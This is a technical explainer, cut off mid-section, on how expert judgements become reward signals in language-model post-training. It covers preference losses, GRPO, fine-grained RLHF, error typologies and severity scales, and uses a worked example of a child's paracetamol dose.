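# What expert feedback must tell a trainer, and how reward models can keep it

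## How an expert's judgement becomes a training signal

Expert feedback, in the training of large language models, is a specialist's judgement of an answer a model has written, such as a paediatrician's judgement of a dose or a structural engineer's of a load calculation. Developers mostly use such judgements after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to continue text from a large body of writing. A pretrained model can produce many different answers to the same question, some good and some dangerous. Post-training, the stage that follows, changes how likely the model is to give each one. The best-known way of doing this with human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most RLHF uses only a record of which of two answers somebody preferred.

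An expert who compares two answers usually knows much more than which one is better. She can name the mistake, judge how large it is, explain how to correct it, estimate the harm it could do, and say how sure she is. How much of that knowledge reaches the model depends on the steps between her verdict and the model's next answer.

### A question about paracetamol

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) to give a feverish child who weighs 10 kg. The chatbot writes three answers. Answer A is fluent and reassuring, and gives the dose as 1,500 mg. Answer B gives 150 mg but has spelling mistakes. Answer C gives 150 mg in clean prose but leaves out the maximum daily dose.

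Anyone can look up the right dose. The World Health Organization's formulary for children, a reference book of medicines and doses, gives 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to 1 g, every 4 to 6 hours as necessary, with at most four doses in 24 hours (WHO, 2010). For this child, that is 150 mg a dose and at most 600 mg a day. *Paracetamol*, a dosing guide for staff at Perth Children's Hospital, gives the same oral dose and a usual daily limit of 60 mg/kg, which is also 600 mg for this child. The single dose in answer A is ten times the right dose and two and a half times what the child may have in a whole day. It also exceeds WHO's 1 g limit for a single dose, which applies whatever the child weighs.

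British home packs of paracetamol give doses by age rather than weight. A UK government notice, *Paracetamol*, explains that weight-based dosing is standard in hospitals but not always practical for parents. Patient.info, a health information site, lists 120 mg for a child aged six months to one year. A careful paediatrician might therefore hesitate between 120 mg and 150 mg for a home dose, but she would immediately reject 1,500 mg.

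### From a verdict to a score

In this method, the model being trained is called the policy, because we can see it as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy first samples several answers to the same prompt, with some randomness, and the expert reads two of them. Here she reads A and B and marks B as better.

An expert cannot read every answer a training run produces, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the judgements they have collected and use it in the expert's place. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

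Fitting it requires some assumption about how numbers relate to preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952: the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, write it as

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

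where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the reward. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Adding 100 to every score would change none of these figures, so a reward has no meaning on its own, only next to another reward for the same prompt.

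The trainer then looks for the reward model under which the recorded preferences are most probable. That amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other.

The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the rejected one, and large when it scores them the wrong way round. If A and B get the same score, the loss on this pair is 0.69. If B leads by 2, the loss drops to 0.13, and if A leads by 2, it rises to 2.13. The size of the correction is proportional to one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the expert's choice. That quantity is 0.12 when B leads by 2 and 0.88 when A leads by 2.

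On a single pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but more and more slowly. The other data mostly limit how wide the gap gets. If people choose one sort of answer over another 88% of the time, a gap of about 2 fits best. The formula doesn't include the dose, so it treats "B over A" exactly as it would if A had merely been a little wordy. Afsharrad and colleagues note more generally that a binary comparison leaves out how much better the preferred answer is.

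### From a score to a changed policy

Reinforcement learning can begin once the reward model is ready. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. What counts as a high score depends on the prompt, since a 4 is good where the policy usually gets 1 but poor where it usually gets 6. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than the policy's typical answer to the same prompt.

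A common way of estimating it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The loop runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of questions and sample a group of answers to each from the current policy.
2. Run the reward model on every answer.
3. Compare each score with the average of its group to get the advantage.
4. Update the policy, then start again with a new batch.

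In the iterative version in *DeepSeekMath*, the reward model also gets further training as the policy changes. *OR Else* (2026) gives the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\max\big(\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G),\ \delta\big)}$$

The numerator is positive when a score is above the group's average and negative when it is below, and this sets the sign of the advantage. The denominator includes a small $\delta$ to avoid dividing by zero, and it rescales the result by the spread of the group's scores, which has side effects.

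This example treats A, B and C as one group, uses invented scores and leaves out the division. A reward model fitted to many judgements like the paediatrician's might give A −3, B 2 and C 1. The average is 0, so the advantages are −3, +2 and +1, and the policy becomes less likely to write A. A reward model whose scores mostly track fluent prose might instead give A 3, B 0 and C 3. The average is then 2, the advantages are +1, −2 and +1, and the policy becomes more likely to write A, which tells a parent to give 1,500 mg. The calculation and update rule are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what each reward model learned from its labels.

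Because each answer is compared only with the others in its group, a bad answer can earn a positive advantage if the others are worse. If all the sampled answers recommended 1,500 mg and one of them added a line about calling a doctor, that one would probably score higher than the rest, and training would reinforce the whole answer, including the dose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links this relative comparison to the habit of running GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods.

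When the reward model gives one score for the whole answer, every token (a word or a piece of one) receives the same advantage, so training rewards or penalizes the polite opening of answer A as much as the wrong number. Standard GRPO also has two limits on how far the policy moves. It clips the objective, so that changing an answer's probability by a large factor in one update adds little to the objective, and it adds a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. Neither limit corrects the policy's direction if the scores are wrong.

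### The full verdict, and the label

The paediatrician's possible comments on answer A depend partly on how that much paracetamol affects a child. Perth Children's Hospital's *Poisoning* guideline puts the threshold for liver injury after an acute overdose at around 200 mg/kg. One dose of 1,500 mg gives this child 150 mg/kg, which is below that threshold. But the usual schedule allows another dose after four to six hours, and two doses make 300 mg/kg. The *Paracetamol poisoning* guideline from the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne calls for assessment of any child who has taken more than 200 mg/kg, at once or over 24 hours.

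According to the Perth guideline, the antidote, acetylcysteine, almost always prevents liver injury if given within eight hours of ingestion. Royal Children's Hospital clinicians warn that signs of liver damage may take 48 to 72 hours to develop. A parent who trusted the answer could easily see nothing wrong until the best time for treatment had passed.

Other facts lower the estimate. Both hospitals describe liver failure as rare or uncommon, though the Melbourne guideline is referring to patients who get treatment. Following answer A, a parent would also have to give 60 ml of the 25 mg/ml oral liquid that WHO lists, instead of 6 ml. That volume would make some parents stop, but not all.

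With this in hand, her verdict on answer A has five parts. The wording and the percentages are illustrative.

| Kind of information | Definition | Verdict on answer A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error category | The kind of mistake the answer contains. | Factual error, in the dose. |
| Error magnitude | How far the answer departs from a right answer to the same question. | Ten times too high. |
| Direction of fix | What change would make the answer better. | Multiply 15 mg by the child's 10 kg and write 150 mg. |
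| Stakes | The expected cost of the error to the people affected, given how the answer will be used. | High: a parent may act on it tonight with nobody checking, and a second dose passes the level at which liver injury becomes likely enough to worry about. |
| Calibrated confidence | How sure the expert is, on a scale where her stated confidence matches how often she is right. | 99% sure that 1,500 mg is wrong; 80% sure that 150 mg is a better home dose than 120 mg. |

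The binary label for the same piece of work consists of the prompt, the two answers and a mark showing that B was preferred. It includes nothing from the right-hand column. The paediatrician would have produced an identical label if A had given the correct dose in a rude tone. Researchers disagree about whether a large number of such labels can make up for what each one leaves out.

### What makes a signal useful

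A longer record is only worth having if it changes what the policy does in ways the expert would endorse. Those changes have to appear on questions she never saw, as well as on this parent's question.

A policy trained on "B beats A" might become more likely to do any of three things. It might write "150 mg" whenever paracetamol comes up, which is half the right dose for a 20 kg child. It might spell carelessly. Or it might work out the dose from the child's weight and check that the result is plausible. This third habit would carry over to other drugs, such as ibuprofen, for which WHO gives 5 to 10 mg/kg, or 50 to 100 mg for a 10 kg child, and morphine, for which WHO warns that a misplaced decimal point gives ten times the intended dose. The label fits all three lessons equally well, but the paediatrician's fix, with the multiplication written out, favours the third, which is the one she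 would want.

Spillover of this kind is hard to avoid. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, describe post-training as learning which of a model's existing abilities to apply to which questions. In their formal model, there are far more possible questions than the model can tell apart, so it must handle many of them alike, and a change made for one affects the others. They present this as a stylised picture and acknowledge a lively debate about how post-training really works. The evidence they cite includes findings that reinforcement learning on a single example works well and that models already show reasoning behaviours before post-training. If they are roughly right, an expert's verdict on one dose is always, in effect, a verdict on how the model answers all the questions it handles in the same way.

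### Experts and crowds

Much preference data comes from crowd workers, whom developers hire to compare answers without requiring knowledge of the subject. This works well for many purposes. Most people can tell whether an email sounds polite, and if one worker is careless, the trainer can ask four more and take the majority view.

Zhao and colleagues count low cost and easy scaling among the attractions of preference data. These advantages shrink when only a paediatrician can give the preference. Paediatricians are few and their time is expensive, so a trainer can seldom afford five opinions on every pair. Replacing them with a larger crowd doesn't help much, because voting removes only the mistakes that people make independently. Workers who don't know the dose will tend to choose A because it reads better than B, so more votes would make the wrong label look more certain.

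The trainer also has less chance of catching a mistake. In coding, formal theorem proving and exams with fixed answers, a program can check the result, and Zhao and colleagues credit such checks with the largest recent gains in reasoning. They contrast these fields with tasks such as research reports and trip planning, where success comes in degrees and a person has to judge it. The paracetamol question can be checked only in part. A trainer can use a formulary to confirm the 150 mg, but not to decide whether C's missing daily limit is worse than B's spelling, or whether the age band on the packet would serve this parent better. On those points the trainer has only the paediatrician's word, and unless she says how sure she is, the trainer can't tell a guess from a firm judgement.

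## Error category and location

The paediatrician's verdict on answer A begins "factual error, in the dose". "Factual error" is the error category, the kind of mistake she found. "In the dose" is its location, which she could give more exactly by highlighting "1,500 mg". A trainer needs both, because a factual error can occur anywhere in an answer and a highlighted phrase can be wrong in several ways.

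Neither the category nor the location explains why the model wrote 1,500. It may have misplaced a decimal point, used the wrong weight or repeated a figure from a text about adults. The paediatrician can see the category and the location on the page, but she can only guess at the cause, and she has to guess if her list of categories includes something like "arithmetic slip". If answer A had shown its working, she could tell an arithmetic error ("15 mg × 10 kg = 1,500 mg") from correct arithmetic with the wrong weight ("15 mg × 100 kg = 1,500 mg"). She can't do that from a bare "1,500 mg". The same problem arises in translation. In *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, Lommel, Popović and Burchardt give the example of an English noun that lacks its plural -s. One annotator may call it a grammar error, and another a mistranslation of a noun that the system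 took for a singular.

### Omissions and overlaps

Answer C's fault is that it omits the daily limit, so it has no wrong words to highlight. When a translation left something out, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, told annotators to highlight the missing passage in the original. An answer to a parent's question has no original text, so the paediatrician would need another document that shows what a complete answer includes. For C, she could mark the line in the WHO formulary that sets the daily limit.

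Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used this solution for question answering. Each question came with Wikipedia passages. Annotators marked the passage sentences whose content the model had left out, and labeled the whole answer "incomplete". Judging an omission depends more on the choice of reference than judging a false statement does. No formulary would support 1,500 mg for this child, but C is incomplete only if a good answer to this parent ought to state the limit. An expert writing for nurses might decide otherwise.

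Some sentences have two faults. Suppose an answer to the parent adds that paracetamol is an antibiotic, which is false and irrelevant to the dose. Wu and colleagues told annotators to give each span (a highlighted stretch of text) one label, and to mark an irrelevant span as irrelevant even if it was also false. Freitag and colleagues told annotators to record only the most severe error in a stretch of text and to break ties by choosing the category listed first, with accuracy listed before fluency and style. The sentence about antibiotics would therefore be labelled irrelevant under Wu's rule and probably inaccurate under Freitag's.

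In the data that Wu and colleagues collected, 76% of the marked spans were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and 24% were factual errors, but under these rules the second figure leaves out false statements inside irrelevant spans. They left sentences marked only as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent out of the reward model's factuality training, so that it wouldn't learn to treat such false statements as true. For medical answers, it seems better to let the expert mark the same words as both irrelevant and false, since a parent may act on a false sentence whether or not it answers the question. The scoring formula then has to avoid penalizing those words twice by accident.

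### The MQM typology

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a hierarchy of error categories widely used in machine translation. It came out of European Union research projects between 2012 and 2018, and users can prune or extend it. W3C, a web standards body, publishes a version with eight main branches: accuracy, fluency, terminology, locale convention, style, verity, design and internationalization. Errors that fit none of these are classed as "other".

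Freitag and colleagues simplified this for general translation. Professional translators read each document in order, highlighted every error as narrowly as they could, and gave each one a category and a severity grade. The table shows part of their list, with rough equivalents for answers about paracetamol.

| Category | Meaning in translation | Equivalent in a paracetamol answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
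| Accuracy: mistranslation | The translation misrepresents the original. | The 1,500 mg in answer A |
| Accuracy: omission | Content from the original is missing. | The missing daily limit in answer C |
| Accuracy: addition | The translation has content that the original lacks. | A claim that no reference supports |
| Fluency: spelling | A word has the wrong spelling or capitals. | The misspellings in answer B |
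| Terminology | A term is non-standard or wrong for the context. | "Acetaminophen", to a British parent |
| Style: awkward | The wording is clumsy. | A stiff or tangled sentence |
| Non-translation | The text is too garbled for anyone to separate its errors. | An answer of jumbled words |

The equivalent for accuracy is inexact. In translation, accuracy means faithfulness to the original, so a faithful translation of a false sentence counts as accurate. An answer to a parent has to be true, and the expert or her reference book has to supply the standard for judging it.

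Breaking errors down by category can show a developer what to work on. In English-to-German translation, Freitag and colleagues found that punctuation made up 20% of all errors, but annotators graded only 0.2% of those as major. Accuracy errors made up 42%, and 24% of those were major. One of the best systems was excellent in fluency but weaker in accuracy, and another was outstanding in accuracy but average in fluency. Human translators did better than the machines in nearly every category, but they more often added words the source didn't support, perhaps to make the text read well.

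Having to point to errors might also make raters fairer, but expertise probably explains most of the difference in how raters ranked one set of human translations in the study. These translations paraphrased freely, and crowd workers who gave only an overall score ranked them below two machine systems. Translators using MQM ranked them above every machine, and so did professional translators who gave only an overall score.

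### Sending the penalty to the right sentence

Wu and colleagues designed a method in 2023, Fine-Grained RLHF, that uses location and category to reward or penalize separate parts of an answer.

Their first experiment had only one category, toxicity, so it mostly tests location. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and used an automatic detector to score toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the training gave a single reward at the end, equal to one minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other gave a reward after each sentence,

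$$r_j = T(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - T(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

where $T$ is the toxicity score of the text up to that point. When we add these rewards up, the middle terms cancel and leave the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity. Apart from a constant, that is the same total as the single reward. The two versions therefore agree on how good each text is and differ only in where the reward arrives.

Sentence-level rewards lowered toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081. These scores are averages across prompts, using the most toxic of four samples for each. Toxicity also fell in fewer training steps, and the text was slightly more fluent. Wu and colleagues tuned the versions separately and chose a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model in the sentence-level one, so the rewards weren't the only difference. Still, location alone seems to have helped a good deal.

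The second experiment added categories. Annotators marked three types of error in answers to factual questions, and a separate reward model learned each type:

- **Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence.** The model judges each part of a sentence, splitting at commas and semicolons, and gives +1 for no error and −1 for an error.
- **Incorrect or unverifiable facts.** The model gives the same +1 or −1 to each whole sentence.
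- **Incomplete information.** The model gives one score to the whole answer, having learned from pairs in which one answer left out less than the other.

The reward at token $t$ is then

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward model for error type $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else, so the reward for each segment is applied at its last token. The last term is the usual penalty for drift from the original model $P_{\text{init}}$, where $P_\theta$ is the current policy, $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the text before it.

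Suppose answer A consists of three short sentences: a reassurance, the dose, and advice to keep the child drinking. All three are relevant and only the dose is false. With the weights that Wu and colleagues used, 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for facts, the reassurance and the advice each score 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, while the dose scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The formula penalizes the right sentence, but the total is still positive, at 1.4, because it penalizes a false dose no more than a trivial factual error.

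The penalty then has to reach the tokens that caused it. Wu and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, in which a second network predicts how much reward is still to come. PPO credits or blames each token for later differences between the reward and the prediction, and gives less weight to differences further away. At their setting of 0.95 per token, a difference 20 tokens after a token counts directly for about 36% as much as one at the token itself. A difference doesn't count against tokens that come after it, so the later advice about drinking isn't penalized for the dose.

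For comparison, the same annotators gave ordinary preferences between pairs of answers. Each task took about six minutes per question. In a human evaluation on 200 test questions, the model trained on typed errors made fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevance-type errors than the model trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest. Preference training made irrelevance-type errors more common than before.

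On overall quality, evaluators preferred the new method in 30.5% of cases (61 questions) and the preference-trained model in 24.5% (49 questions), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap in completeness, 39 against 19, is much less likely to be due to chance. So the method improved the things annotators had marked, but the evidence that people liked its answers better overall is weak.

This may be partly because overall preferences were hard to learn. The reward model for preferences matched the annotators' choice in only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The reward model for completeness matched it in 70.9% of its own pairs. These models were small, and larger ones might learn more from the same preferences.

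### Changing the balance between kinds of error

With one reward model per category, a trainer can change the weights $w_k$ and rerun reinforcement learning without going back to the annotators. Wu and colleagues kept the weights for facts and completeness fixed and tried three different weights for relevance.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Sentence parts with no irrelevance-type error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score |
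| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

These percentages and scores come from the reward models themselves, and the one for facts was right only about 78% of the time and the one for relevance about 70%. But Wu and colleagues also read 30 sets of answers and found the expected pattern in 24.

Giving the relevance model more weight made answers shorter, less complete and less factual. The paper's explanation is that the policy stopped quoting background from the passages, and that background was mostly true. Removing the relevance model raised average length from 102 to 179 because the policy copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality model, the policy answered directly and invented a lot.

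For the parent's question, a trainer who weighted relevance too heavily might train the policy to treat the daily limit as padding, turning a good answer into answer C. With separate categories, the trainer can see this happen and lower the weight on relevance. A binary label merges relevance, accuracy and completeness into one choice, so the trainer would have to infer the trade-off from many pairs or ask the annotators again.

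### Error types in mathematical reasoning

In a mathematical solution, the natural way to locate an error is by step. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model scores only the final answer. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduces PathFinder-PRM, a process reward model that decides what kind of error a step contains before scoring it.

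PathFinder-PRM distinguishes two types. A math error is a mistake in arithmetic, algebra or the use of a formula. A consistency error is a conflict with the question, an earlier step or a known constraint. In the two versions of answer A's working, "15 × 10 = 1,500" is a math error and "100 kg" is a consistency error. The model reads each step twice:

1. On the first pass it predicts both labels at once, so that neither prediction can influence the other.
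2. On the second pass it reads the step again with those labels attached and estimates the chance that the step is both correct and useful. That probability is the reward.

The training set has about 400,000 solutions, of which about 345,000 come from PRM800K, where people had marked steps as good, correct but unhelpful, or wrong. Those marks don't include the type of error, so Pala and colleagues had another language model assign types to the wrong steps. They discarded any case where that model found no error in a step that a person had marked wrong. This method adds categories to old labels with little human work, but the check doesn't catch a consistency error that the model has labeled as a math error.

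The table compares PathFinder-PRM with two altered versions and with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on about 1.5 million automatic annotations. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, and PRMBench tests it on subtler faults such as circular reasoning. In guided search, the reward model chooses among steps that another model proposes, and the score is the average percentage of problems solved across six problem sets.

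| Model | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Guided search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PathFinder-PRM | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
| With both error types merged into one | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
| With no separate error-detection pass | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 46.8 |

The second row is the best test of categories, because it keeps the two passes and removes only the distinction between error types. That distinction added 2.5 points on ProcessBench and 0.4 on PRMBench. It also added 2.9 points in guided search, but almost all of that gain comes from two small competition sets, AIME24 with 30 problems and AMC23 with 40, where it amounts to about six more problems solved. On two of the four other sets, the version that merged the types did slightly better. Distinguishing error types seems to help a reward model find mistakes, but there is less evidence that it leads to better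 solutions.

### Disagreement between annotators

All this depends on labels that annotators may not agree on. Lommel and colleagues had professional translators mark MQM errors in 150 sentences for each of four language directions. Agreement averaged 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on overall quality in translation competitions was slightly better but still not high, with averages from 0.32 to 0.40.

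Much of the disagreement was about where an error began and ended. In one Spanish sentence, the translation had "había sido" ("had been") instead of "había ido" ("had gone"). One annotator highlighted "sido" and another highlighted both words. Kappa was calculated word by word, so this counted as partial disagreement even though both had seen the error. Two annotators of that sentence had a kappa of 0.53 despite finding the same types of error.

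Trainers can avoid some of this disagreement by using larger units. Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on exact boundaries, but two annotators agreed on 83% of sentence parts when marking irrelevance-type errors, 92% of sentences when checking facts and 85% of answers when judging completeness. Some of that agreement is chance. Annotators called 75% of answers incomplete, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. Correcting for this turns the 85% into a kappa of about 0.6, which is still twice what Lommel and colleagues found, though Wu's annotators had a much easier task.

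Larger units don't help when annotators disagree about the category itself. Another word in the same Spanish sentence, "Es", could count as a mistranslation, an omission or an agreement error, depending on which correct sentence the annotator had in mind. Freitag and colleagues found that one of their six English-to-German annotators used "awkward style" freely while another hardly used it. Lommel and colleagues expect some disagreement to remain however good the instructions are. Merging categories that annotators confuse is sensible if training would treat them alike. Wu and colleagues did this when they reduced five types of span error to two.

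Annotators can also start from a draft set of annotations. W3C's *MQM Terminology* uses "issue" for a potential error, usually flagged by software, that no person has yet confirmed. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that raters who started with annotations from good automatic systems produced better ratings than raters who started from scratch, with no extra human annotation. The ratings were judged against other re-annotated ratings, which may favour the method somewhat.

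Some researchers drop categories. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators still highlight errors and mark their severity, but they give an overall score instead of naming each error. In a test on 13 sets of English-to-German translations, this was faster and cheaper than MQM at the same quality level, and it didn't need MQM experts. Entrants in a translation error-detection task for EMNLP (2026), a language-processing conference, must also find and grade each error without categorizing it. This is good evidence that categories add little when the aim is to rank systems. But a trainer who wants to change the balance between false statements and omissions still needs categories that distinguish the two.

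### Missing categories and unhelpful detail

A fixed list can also leave out errors that matter. *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* (Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues, 2024) proposed a new typology because MQM was oriented towards European languages and fell short for Asian ones. Freitag and colleagues added the "non-translation" category only after a pilot showed that they needed it.

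An "other" class helps, but it doesn't reliably show when the list is missing a category. In the English-to-German data it held only 0.5% of errors, which could mean that the list was nearly complete or that annotators put odd cases in the nearest category. A missing category is more serious in training, because a policy isn't penalized for a fault that no reward model covers. The three reward models in Fine-Grained RLHF might well give top scores to an accurate, relevant and complete answer that insulted the parent. Keeping an overall preference alongside the categories would give the trainer some chance of noticing such a fault.

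Collecting more detail can produce a worse reward model. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied about 5,000 computer-generated images that people had rated for how well they satisfied a prompt. One reward model learned directly from the average rating. Others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was distorted, bright or funny, or whether its objects matched the prompt, and combined those predictions into a score. The direct model predicted people's ratings better and needed fewer labels. When new raters compared images picked by the two kinds of model, they preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest.

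Detailed feedback also took longer to give. Raters spent about 53 seconds on an overall comparison and about 186 seconds in total on separate comparisons for eight attributes.

Three features of the experiment limit what this result shows. The attribute scores used in training came from a vision-language model and may have differed from the scores people would give. The detailed reward models could combine attributes only as a weighted sum. And the researchers didn't know which attributes the raters had cared about. So Collins and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which an artificial rule labelled images good or bad according to whether they were photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model that learned those three attributes did better than the direct one. Adding further attributes made little difference, and using only the wrong ones made performance much worse.

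Which categories are on the list therefore seems to matter more than how many there are, and an expert has an advantage here because she can explain what decided her verdict. A trainer can test a list before paying for thousands of labels by collecting categories and overall preferences on a small sample and checking whether the categories predict the preferences. If the list had "spelling" and "tone" but no "wrong dose", the paediatrician could not record why she chose answer B over answer A.

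## Error magnitude

The paediatrician also recorded the magnitude of the error in answer A, which is its distance from a right answer to the same question. The dose was ten times too high. Doses of 1,500 mg and 165 mg would have the same error category and location, because both are factual errors in the dose, but the first error is much larger.

Suppose the correct dose is 150 mg and the policy answers the parent three times, with 1,500 mg, 300 mg and 165 mg. If the reward model only checks whether a dose is right, all three answers get the same score, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the score falls with distance from 150 mg, the policy becomes less likely to write 1,500 mg and more likely to write 165 mg, which is still wrong but closer to the correct dose.

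Someone has to choose how to measure the distance between an answer and the correct one. For doses, a ratio makes more sense than a difference in milligrams, since an extra 100 mg is a much larger error for a baby than for an adult. Where there is more than one right answer, it seems fair to measure from the nearest. For example, if some packets say 120 mg and the formulary says 150 mg, a dose of 180 mg would count as 20% too high rather than 50%.

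Many errors have no natural numerical size. For example, there is no obvious number for how wrong answer C is when it leaves out the daily limit, so the expert has to use a grade such as "minor" or "major". These grades are ordinal feedback, which means they are ranked, but the expert hasn't said how far apart they are.

### Magnitude, stakes and severity

If a chatbot tells someone in Britain to dial 998 instead of 999 in an emergency, only one digit is wrong, but the caller won't reach an ambulance. If it tells a curious reader that an ancient army had 500,000 soldiers when the best estimate is 50,000, the error is proportionally as large as the one in answer A, but it harms almost nobody.

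A phone number either works or doesn't, so 998 is arguably not a small error, and magnitude may not be worth recording for all-or-nothing answers like this. But the error is alarming because of the caller's situation, since the same mistake in a pub quiz would lose only one point.

Most annotation schemes ask for a single grade, severity, which covers both. In MQM, a scheme for annotating translation errors, the grade also sets how much an error counts. Freitag and colleagues counted a minor error as 1 point, a major error as 5, and text too garbled to annotate as 25. Schemes with a separate critical grade often give critical errors 25 points too.

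The weight given to an error can decide which answer ranks higher. If answer B has six minor spelling mistakes, it gets 6 penalty points. Answer A gets 5 points and ranks higher if the annotator grades its dose error as major, but gets 25 and ranks lower if she grades it as critical.

The definitions of the grades mix magnitude with stakes. An MQM error can be major because it greatly changes the meaning, which is a matter of magnitude, or because it is in a prominent place. Definitions of "critical" usually refer to stakes, such as consequences for health, safety, money or the law. An annotator might sensibly mark the 998 error as critical and the army error as major, but a trainer who saw only those grades would conclude that 998 was further from the truth.

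Newer scales have the same mixture. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scores factual answers from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. Low scores are for imprecise answers that keep the gist, scores of 2.5 to 3 for errors that would mislead a typical reader, and the top scores for invented information. These are three different properties, so an invented figure that happened to be nearly right would be hard to score.

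Even a mixed scale can show differences between models with the same error rate. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong on 58.6% of the questions, but DeepSeek's mistakes were more often severe. In the curves that Wang fitted to their more serious errors, errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek and about 13 times rarer for Ministral.

Raters applied the scale fairly consistently. On 519 answers, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.66, where 1 is perfect, and the reliability of three raters' average was 0.85. But merging the nine levels into seven or five changed the ranking of the models a lot, so the comparison depends heavily on the choice of scale.

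### Grading the gap between two answers

Most graded data for reward models comes from comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators compare each pair of answers and say whether the preferred one was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could declare both answers invalid.

These grades measure the gap between two answers, not how far either one is from the truth. If one answer set the child's dose at 1,500 mg and another set it at 1,400 mg, the second would be slightly better but still dangerous. The option to reject both answers catches such cases, but Wang and colleagues left those judgements out of the data, so the reward model didn't learn from them.

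The annotation guidelines also base the grades on whether an answer is correct, not on how far off it is. Annotators had to choose "much better" whenever one answer was correct and the other wasn't. B therefore beats A by the top grade, but 150 mg would also beat 165 mg by the top grade if the annotator counted 165 mg as wrong. "Slightly better" was only for equally correct answers. The guidelines treat an incomplete answer as less correct than a complete one, so B would probably beat C by the middle grade, despite B's spelling.

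Annotators often disagreed about the grades. Agreement on the raw labels was 0.489, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely and the 22% where the rounded average was zero. Agreement rose to 0.878, but removing disagreements was bound to raise it.

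The cleaning seems to have helped. In a separate test, putting the widely spread pairs back lowered the reward model's benchmark score from 93.7 to 92.7. A trainer with one paediatrician can't clean data this way, because there are no other labels to compare hers with.

### Five losses for the same pair

Researchers have added grades to the plain Bradley-Terry loss in several ways. Write $\Delta$ for the reward gap, the preferred answer's reward minus the other's. The losses are then:

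$$\begin{aligned}
\text{plain:}\quad & -\log\sigma(\Delta)\\
\text{margin:}\quad & -\log\sigma(\Delta-m)\\
\text{scaled:}\quad & -m\log\sigma(\Delta)\\
\text{soft label:}\quad & -p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\\
\text{ordinal:}\quad & -\log\big[\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-\Delta)-\sigma(\zeta_k-\Delta)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $m$ is a number the trainer assigns to each grade, $p$ is a probability assigned to each grade, and $\zeta_k$ and $\zeta_{k+1}$ are the lower and upper limits of the range of gaps for grade $k$.

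Suppose the paediatrician grades B as much better than A, but the reward model scores B only 1 point higher. The table gives the loss and the correction, which is how strongly training pushes to widen the gap between the two scores. Wang and colleagues calculated the first three losses. The ordinal row assumes that the top grade starts at a gap of 2.5.

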